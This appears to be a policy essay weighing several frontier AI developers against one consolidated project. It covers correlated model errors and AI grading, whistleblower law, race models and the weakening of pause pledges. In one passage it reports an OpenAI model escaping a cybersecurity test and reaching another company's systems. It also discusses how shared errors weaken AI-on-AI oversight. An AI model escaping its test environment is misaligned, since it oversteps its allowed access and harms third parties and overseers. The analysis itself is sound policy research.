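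The method may be coming back. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and that people have begun trying this. If the same few models write all the versions, the programs will be less independent than the students' were.

### Do models from different companies make the same errors?

There is now good evidence that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure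 was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for how confident each model was. If this trend has continued, the leading companies' models are probably worse at catching one another's errors than a random pair of models would be.

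Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where the arithmetic is the same as for catching flaws. Each of 20 firms used a model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.75^20 of them, or 0.3%, would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Presumably some of these were weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared error accounts for only part of the difference.

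The multiple-choice results probably overstate the problem as well. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models, so models should agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. Answer keys also contain errors, so two models that agree on a "mistake" may both be right.

More importantly, models that make the same factual errors may not share the same safety failures. Models learn facts from much the same public text, but each company decides later in training what its models should refuse and whom they should obey. In the 2025 exchange, GPT-4.1 helped with requests that Claude refused, and in the study with 300,000 queries, each company's models had a distinct pattern of priorities. But OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 also behaved quite differently from each other, so a single project that trained its models in several ways would keep some of this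 variety.

Shared errors matter most when models do the testing. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model that graded others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same company, as they do when a developer uses its own models to check each other. Anthropic avoided this case when it used Claude to grade OpenAI's models.

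### Is duplication a safeguard or a trap?

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Reformers at the time regarded two agencies doing one job as waste. Landau described a flight that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He argued that airliners are reliable and adaptable because they are full of duplication. Engineers can build a system of almost any desired reliability from unreliable parts if there are enough of them and each fails independently.

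His second argument was that when nobody knows the right way to do something, the rational course is to try several competing strategies at once, which he called "a policy of redundancy" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*). This fits AI safety well, because no one yet knows how to make a model more capable than people reliably safe. A single project might choose one method and discover too late that it doesn't work. This argument doesn't require complete independence either, only that the developers try different things.

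Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, challenged the faith in redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After September 11, 2001, experts had urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities, and Sagan gave three reasons why this might make them less secure. The first was hidden common failures, because every new guard is another insider who might help a thief. The second was shirking, since each guard may pay less attention if others are watching too. The third was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. The space shuttle Challenger disaster illustrates both the first and third. The shuttle's booster joints had two rubber seals, and the backup gave managers some of the confidence to launch in unusual cold, but the cold stiffened both seals.

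Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* suggested other ways extra guards might backfire, such as by weakening the guards' belief that their work is valued, and cited some evidence of these effects at American nuclear plants. But Bunn concluded that neither these arguments nor Sagan's showed extra guards to be useless, only that the number needs careful thought. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common failures.

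Of Sagan's mechanisms, common failures are the most serious for AI developers, given the evidence on shared errors. Shirking is less of a worry among competing developers than among guards, because a developer might gain by exposing a rival, while guards on the same force gain nothing by exposing one another. Developers could still shirk if each cut back its own tests, assuming that rivals or government institutes would find whatever it missed. In the game-theoretic model in Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), which addresses a related problem, duplication helps a government most when none of its agencies shares its goals, and helps less when even one does. By that reasoning, an overseer who already has one trustworthy developer gains less from adding others.

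If tests by rivals become a seal of approval, people could trust them too much. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer. Companies that need each other's approval have a reason to test each other's models leniently, but a customer or minister who hears that a competitor has tested a model might reasonably assume that the competitor tried hard to break it.

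Landau's case is therefore stronger where developers use different methods, keep up their own testing, and benefit from reporting what they find. Timing matters just as much, because a rival that can test a model only after its release will often catch a flaw too late. The agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI abandoned would have allowed testing only after release. The developer also has to act on the warning. Developers are now mostly free to ignore a rival's findings, so requiring them to respond in writing before release might do more good than adding another competitor.

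A single project could reproduce some of these conditions. It could pay separate teams to attack its models and give access to bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, which found the hacking behaviour even though it isn't a developer. It would have more trouble finding a second frontier model to use as a grader. Models overrate others from their own family, and in Kim and colleagues' tests weaker models underrated stronger ones, because a grader can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. An evaluator who wanted an unrelated grader for the project's best model would have to use a weaker one, probably a Chinese open-weight model. Losing rival frontier models as graders might do only modest harm, because the leading companies' models are already so similar.

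## Is it easier to blow the whistle when there are several developers?

Supporters of plurality argue that staff blow the whistle more readily when there are several developers. Rivals can test a model once it is on sale, but only a developer's own staff know about a warning that managers ignored or a model that has so far run only inside the company. Overseers learn of such things when someone on the staff speaks up.

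Their argument begins with the dissenter's career. Frontier AI research is a narrow trade, and a researcher who angers the only employer in it has to give it up. With several developers, another one may offer a job. Suppose that each of the other n − 1 developers would hire a given dissenter with probability h, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one offer is

1 − (1 − h)^(n − 1)

If h is 50%, the dissenter has an 88% chance of an offer when there are four developers, 50% when there are two and none when there is only one. The first one or two alternatives therefore provide most of the protection. The real figures will be lower if all the companies dislike troublemakers. (A dissenter could also go to a university or an outside evaluator, but that usually means less pay and less access to frontier models.)

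Other developers also employ people who can judge a dissenter's claims. A journalist who hears that a company's bioweapons tests are worthless can ask someone who runs such tests at a competitor. If one project did all the frontier work, nearly everyone with up-to-date knowledge would work under the same management.

Staff who leave can also strengthen a competitor or found a new one, which gives managers a reason to listen to them before they go. But leaving can weaken dissent. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, so fewer remain inside to complain.

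### Departures and warnings since 2021

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recalls. They were free to raise money and start a rival company instead of joining an existing one. If the law had allowed only one project, they could have resigned but not carried on frontier research in their own way. But overseers learned little from their departure, because the founders did not publish a detailed account of their complaints at the time. OpenAI also lost some of the people most likely to object to its later decisions.

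Other OpenAI dissenters could later move to Anthropic. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar work. This is probably the clearest case of a rival reducing the career risk of public criticism.

In that year's dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the pressure on the company came mainly from the press. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox published the terms, and OpenAI backed down. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress,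 rather than move to a rival, and no rival exposed the agreements. Competition may have helped a little, because OpenAI recruited from the same small pool of researchers as its competitors. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements that July, according to the Future of Life Institute.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. Signatures from two companies made the letter harder to dismiss as a quarrel with OpenAI. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, so the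 prospect of a job at a rival evidently did not make them feel safe enough to give their names.

The most widely read warning came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon had worked at both companies. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to get there first, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Someone who had worked in only a single project could not have made that comparison. Even so, the experts who vouched for him most prominently were colleagues rather than people at rival companies. Evan Hubinger and Samuel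 Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly supported parts of his account while still working there.

Coxon shared his own judgment more than secret information. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. By leaving after four months, he gave up his Anthropic shares two months before they would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could in principle have gained from damaging Anthropic. That seems an unlikely motive, since he attacked both companies. But an overseer who hears from someone who has worked at several developers should ask what shares they hold.

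Staff at rival companies can also speak together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Employees of competing companies also signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. A joint statement lets people raise an industry-wide problem without singling out their own employer. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was probably not very risky, though, because OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder signed it too.

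Competition between developers has been less help to people who objected internally and then lost their jobs. OpenAI fired the executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, weeks after she objected to an erotica feature for ChatGPT and raised child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In California, a former xAI engineer is suing over his dismissal, which he says followed repeated warnings about the chatbot Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). A rival might hire either of them, but only a court or an investigator with access to the company's records can establish why they lost their jobs.

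### How companies keep staff quiet

Having several developers does little to help an employee who is still bound by a former employer's contract after changing jobs. Meta, for example, invoked a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, had signed on leaving. She had written a critical memoir, and an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her complaints were mostly not about AI safety, but the same kind of agreement could silence an AI researcher. Some of her criticism still reached the public through the press and Congress, as the book sold widely and she testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025.

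Trade-secret law also limits what rivals can do for a dissenter. A researcher who showed a competitor's experts the internal test results behind a warning could face a lawsuit, and so could the competitor. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets as he left for OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI. A 2016 US law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover showing them to a rival or revealing a danger that is legal. So a competitor's experts can usually comment only on what the dissenter has already made public.

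How freely researchers can change jobs also depends on where they work. California voids most non-compete clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can join a competitor almost immediately. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year.

Employees also do not always use their bargaining power in favour of oversight. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board agreed to reinstate him within days. The job offers helped the staff overrule the board that was supposed to supervise the company.

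Companies' written policies offer some protection, and the Future of Life Institute scored them on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. The four best companies differ a good deal:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about top executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
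| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Secrecy agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks for later retaliation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the other five companies averaged more than 1, and DeepSeek and Z.ai got zero on everything. These scores are low partly because the Institute gave no points where it had no information. Google's score is based largely on its answers to the Institute's survey, so critics can't check it against a published policy.

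A regulator could assemble a much better whistleblowing policy than any company has by taking the best provision from each. But a policy can mean little in practice. The Institute thought Meta's policy scores were reasonable, but criticised the company for undermining the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### Which warnings does the law protect?

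California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reports a problem. Illinois's SB 315 has similar wording.

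The Act's protection is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces these restrictions to late amendments. The Act also does not protect public warnings like Coxon's.

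In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a channel for people who work with a model's developer to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblowing directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it allows them to go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer. The report also has to concern a breach of the law.

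No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the House with the Senate armed services committee's version. A separate discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*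 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has a section against retaliation.

Grassley's bill would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in current protections with an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

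### Dissent inside a classified project

Federal employees already have the protection that Grassley wants for AI companies' staff. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most of them when they report a substantial and specific danger, and since 2013 Congress has extended similar protection to many government contractors. A researcher in an open, civilian government project would therefore have more legal protection than one at OpenAI has now.

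Classification would remove much of this advantage. The Act does not protect the public disclosure of classified information, and it excludes the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Anyone who gave the press classified details of a dangerous experiment could face up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act. Courts have not allowed defendants to argue that the disclosure served the public.

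The government could also withdraw a dissenter's security clearance, the permission to see secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears civil servants' appeals may not review the merits of such a decision. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but appeals go to other officials in the executive branch. If the government classified frontier research and left it with several private companies, losing a clearance would shut a dissenter out of all of them, so having several developers would offer almost no protection.

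Staff whose concerns involve secret information can go to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. Under a 1998 law for the intelligence agencies, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about policy, which could rule out a warning that the project should slow down, the kind AI researchers most often give.

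Officials can also block the channel. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting intelligence director at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Congressional committees obtained it only after the inspector general told them it existed and the press reported on it. Trump dismissed that inspector general in 2020 and about 17 others in January 2025. Even when members of Congress receive a classified warning, they may be unable to discuss it in public or show it to outside experts.

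### What dissent achieved in the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project shows how dissent can fail when one secret organisation employs everyone who understands the subject. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. In a 1985 essay he recalled that security officers had suspected him of spying, and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider their own work.

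In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first, and warned that its sudden use would start an arms race. Arthur Compton, who oversaw their laboratory, passed their report to the secretary of war's office with a note about what he thought it had left out. Days later a panel made up of Compton and three other leading figures in the bomb project, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, advised that they could see no demonstration likely to end the war. No equally knowledgeable group outside the project could give a second opinion.

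Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues then signed a petition to President Truman in July. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until August 1, five days before the attack on Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it. When Szilard later tried to publish it, the Army classified it.

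The scientists had much more influence once they could speak publicly. Many campaigned against a bill they thought would leave atomic energy under military control, and Congress created a civilian commission instead in 1946. Secrecy and war seem to explain the earlier failure at least as well as the lack of a rival project. A second American laboratory under Groves would have given Szilard another place to work, but his petition would still have gone through Groves.

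### What could a public project offer dissenters?

A public project could give its staff rights that companies don't. It would have no shares to withhold and no share price for employees to protect. The First Amendment limits how far a government employer can punish speech, but does not bind private companies. Since *Garcetti v. Ceballos* in 2006, however, it has not protected what public employees say as part of their official duties. Freedom of information law would apply to a federal agency, except to its classified records, and Congress could require regular reports on safety failures.

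Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal process for resolving disputes, modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. When an employee there disputes a safety decision, a three-person panel reviews the case, ideally made up of experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In an AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, but prolonging the pause would require more senior approval. A company could adopt this too, but it would fear falling behind competitors during each pause. A single project would worry less about that, at least if no foreign rival was close to catching up.

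These procedures still need legal backing. The office that handles federal whistleblower complaints has described protection for internal dissent channels as "untested", and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress write that protection into law. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests putting the project's internal auditors on the panel, but they would work for the same project as the people they were judging. Congress could instead consider people with security clearances and secure jobs elsewhere, perhaps at a national laboratory or a university, who would have less to fear from ruling against the project.

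## Does competition make developers take more risks?

Much of the case for consolidation rests on the claim that competition weakens precautions. Developers who fear losing to each other may cut precautions they would all prefer to keep, which is known as a race to the bottom. Competition could also produce a race to the top, in which developers improve their precautions because customers, staff or regulators reward them for it.

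### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what rational teams would do in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

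score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because no other team completes an AI.

The number µ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. That point can make up for the largest possible gap in capability between two teams if µ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap if µ is 4.

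Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's old promise to help a safety-minded rival was, in effect, a promise to act as if e were close to 0. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

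In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose that one team trims its precautions by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. Its carelessness costs it something only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops trimming when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

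s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Additional rivals make the race more dangerous because the gain from cutting corners stays the same, while each team becomes less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity does exactly as much good as halving the number of teams.

When µ = 1 and e = 0.5, s = 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1 with two teams, so both take every precaution and there is no disaster. With five teams, s = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

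### When teams know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for their weakness. A team with capability x chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. If all the teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up (Δ) limits how careful it can be:

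s = Δ / e

The size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
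|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The awkward result is that knowledge can be dangerous. Teams that know nobody's capability are never worse off than the others. With five teams and µ = 4, the risk rises from 4% to 27% when teams that knew only their own capability learn everyone else's, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners. (When µ is 1, the same knowledge lowers the risk a little.)

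Transparency rules could affect how developers race, because in the model, information about rivals' capabilities can make a race worse. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, showed each other how close they were by publishing their pretraining figures. Nothing in the model suggests that publishing *precautions* has the same effect, so a concerned regulator could collect capability figures in confidence and publish safety practices. The two overlap somewhat, because a test for dangerous abilities also measures progress. Developers can also learn a good deal about their rivals' capabilities by using those rivals' products.

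Consolidation is safer in the model partly because the model assumes that a team without rivals has no reason to skip precautions, and that a team that takes every precaution cannot cause a disaster. Real organisations make mistakes and face deadlines even when they have no competitor. NASA was the only American organisation launching astronauts when it lost the Challenger, and pressure to keep to the launch schedule contributed to the accident. Forethought adds that teams inside a single project could still race one another, and that regulation could restrain a race between companies. The model does not include regulators or customers who might prefer a safer product.

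### When the most optimistic developer decides

Several developers can also do more harm than one even when they are not hostile to each other. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered well-meaning parties who share a goal and can each act alone. If each follows its own judgment, somebody acts more often than is good for everyone.

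Suppose four developers could each publish the weights of a model, and publication would do more harm than good. Each tests the model honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. The developer that publishes is the one that most underestimated the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) likens this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may well be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

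Friendlier relations wouldn't solve this, because the parties already want the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each party would be more reluctant to act alone than its own estimate suggests, for instance by waiting until most of the others agree. To bring the group's risk from 34% back to 10%, each of the four developers would have to cut its chance of error to about 2.6%.

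Writers on the forum LessWrong have disputed how serious the curse is. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict every kind of agent. A developer that knows about the problem can correct for it. If three competent rivals could have published a similar model and chose not to, the developer has a reason to doubt its own optimism. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many advances came from people who acted against the consensus of their time, and the AI whistleblowers of recent years also mostly acted alone.

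The unilateralist's curse is worst when one party's action is enough and nobody can undo it. Publishing weights is like this, because anyone may have copied them within hours. Access to a model that stays on the company's own or rented servers is easier to withdraw, and the US government had Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. The curse is also weaker if developers tend to misjudge the same models, because four of them are then not much more likely than one to make a bad release. Similarity between rivals therefore reduces this risk slightly, even though it makes them worse at catching each other's mistakes.

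### The weakened promises to pause

The most direct evidence that competition weakens precautions is that four developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The companies' own documents show they did so to different degrees.

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, recall that the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The policy always had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to cases where any rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent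 safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this had not happened yet. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor repeated in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

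An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out when the company would still delay. If it has a clear lead in building an AI that could do the work of large, top research teams, it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close competitors can show strong safeguards, it will match them, delaying if necessary. The company doesn't promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. This is much the same rule as s = Δ/e, in which the size of the lead limits caution. Version 3.4 of the policy, published in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

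OpenAI had introduced a milder condition in April 2025. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI has weakened its promise but not abandoned it, because its framework still provides for halting development of models that reach its highest danger level, according to the Future of Life Institute.

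In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" and take further measures if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. In the April 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta removed the promise to stop development from that sentence and kept only the measures.

Google DeepMind's position is less clear. One of the Institute's reviewers judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. But under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model can go to outside users only after someone in the company's governance structure has accepted the remaining risk, so the company can still refuse a release. Google DeepMind (2025) described security as "a collective-action problem", since one developer's precautions are worth much less if the others don't take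 them.

It is unclear how much competition contributed to these policy changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite rivals in their policies, but a pause would cost a company money even if it had no rivals, and blaming competitors makes a retreat look more responsible. Williams and Freund also point to another motive for change. Anthropic's old policy could require a pause once a model crossed a threshold, which gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed it.

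These documents also show what developers are willing to promise, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had, and Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever pause. Jacob Coxon's warning about the company was also about what it might do later. So there is good evidence that competition has made companies less willing to make binding commitments, but weaker evidence that it has already made them build more dangerous models.

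### Do developers also copy each other's precautions?

After Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, many of them modelled on it. Google DeepMind became the third developer to have one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all 12 companies had provisions on accountability and on updating their frameworks. The frameworks then became a basis for legislation, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

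Governments, as well as competition, pushed companies to publish frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish them, and many of the frameworks appeared after that. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and still has no framework, so even a promise to governments had limited force. It is hard to say how many companies would have copied Anthropic if no government had asked them to.

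Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund warned in March 2026 that other developers might use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Meta's new wording appeared in April, six weeks after Anthropic's policy. The timing alone doesn't prove that Meta was following Anthropic, and OpenAI had added its clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

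Forethought gives three ways competition might improve safety. Developers may scrutinise their competitors' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can tell when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't judge whether a company has secured its weights against foreign spies or checked an internal model for sabotage.

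Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard, but only if it can do so at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost". Williams and Freund welcomed this as support for a race to the top. A clause like this should help with cheap improvements, such as a better way of testing for jailbreaks, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay or to matching a safeguard that would cost it much more than it cost the rival.

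Developers can loosen some safety commitments while strengthening others. In the same April 2026 update, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models open to misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic replaced its pledge with regular risk reports that also cover some models used only internally. So far, developers seem able to compete while publishing better documents and adding moderately expensive safeguards. Long pauses and security against states are much harder for one company to offer because they take the most time and money.

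### Can one careful developer change the outcome?

Anthropic's argument assumes that a careful developer does more good by staying in the race than by stopping. The race model offers a way to examine this assumption. In the example with five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one team takes every precaution instead and the others stay at 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 0.2%, and the risk of disaster stays at almost 60%.

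However, the other teams have a reason to adjust. With only four serious competitors left, each would choose a safety level of about 1/(0.5 × 4), or 0.5, and the risk would fall to about 50%. In the model, a careful team reduces the danger by effectively leaving the race. Anthropic expects the opposite, because it thinks careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit" if they left the frontier. The model includes neither, since its teams differ only in capability.

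Critics reply that a careful developer sets an example, and that Anthropic has now set a bad one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" It also reports that many outside observers believe the company broke its word. Williams and Freund thought that an actual pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have pushed governments to act. They still preferred an openly weaker policy to a pledge that nobody would keep. But they argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is.

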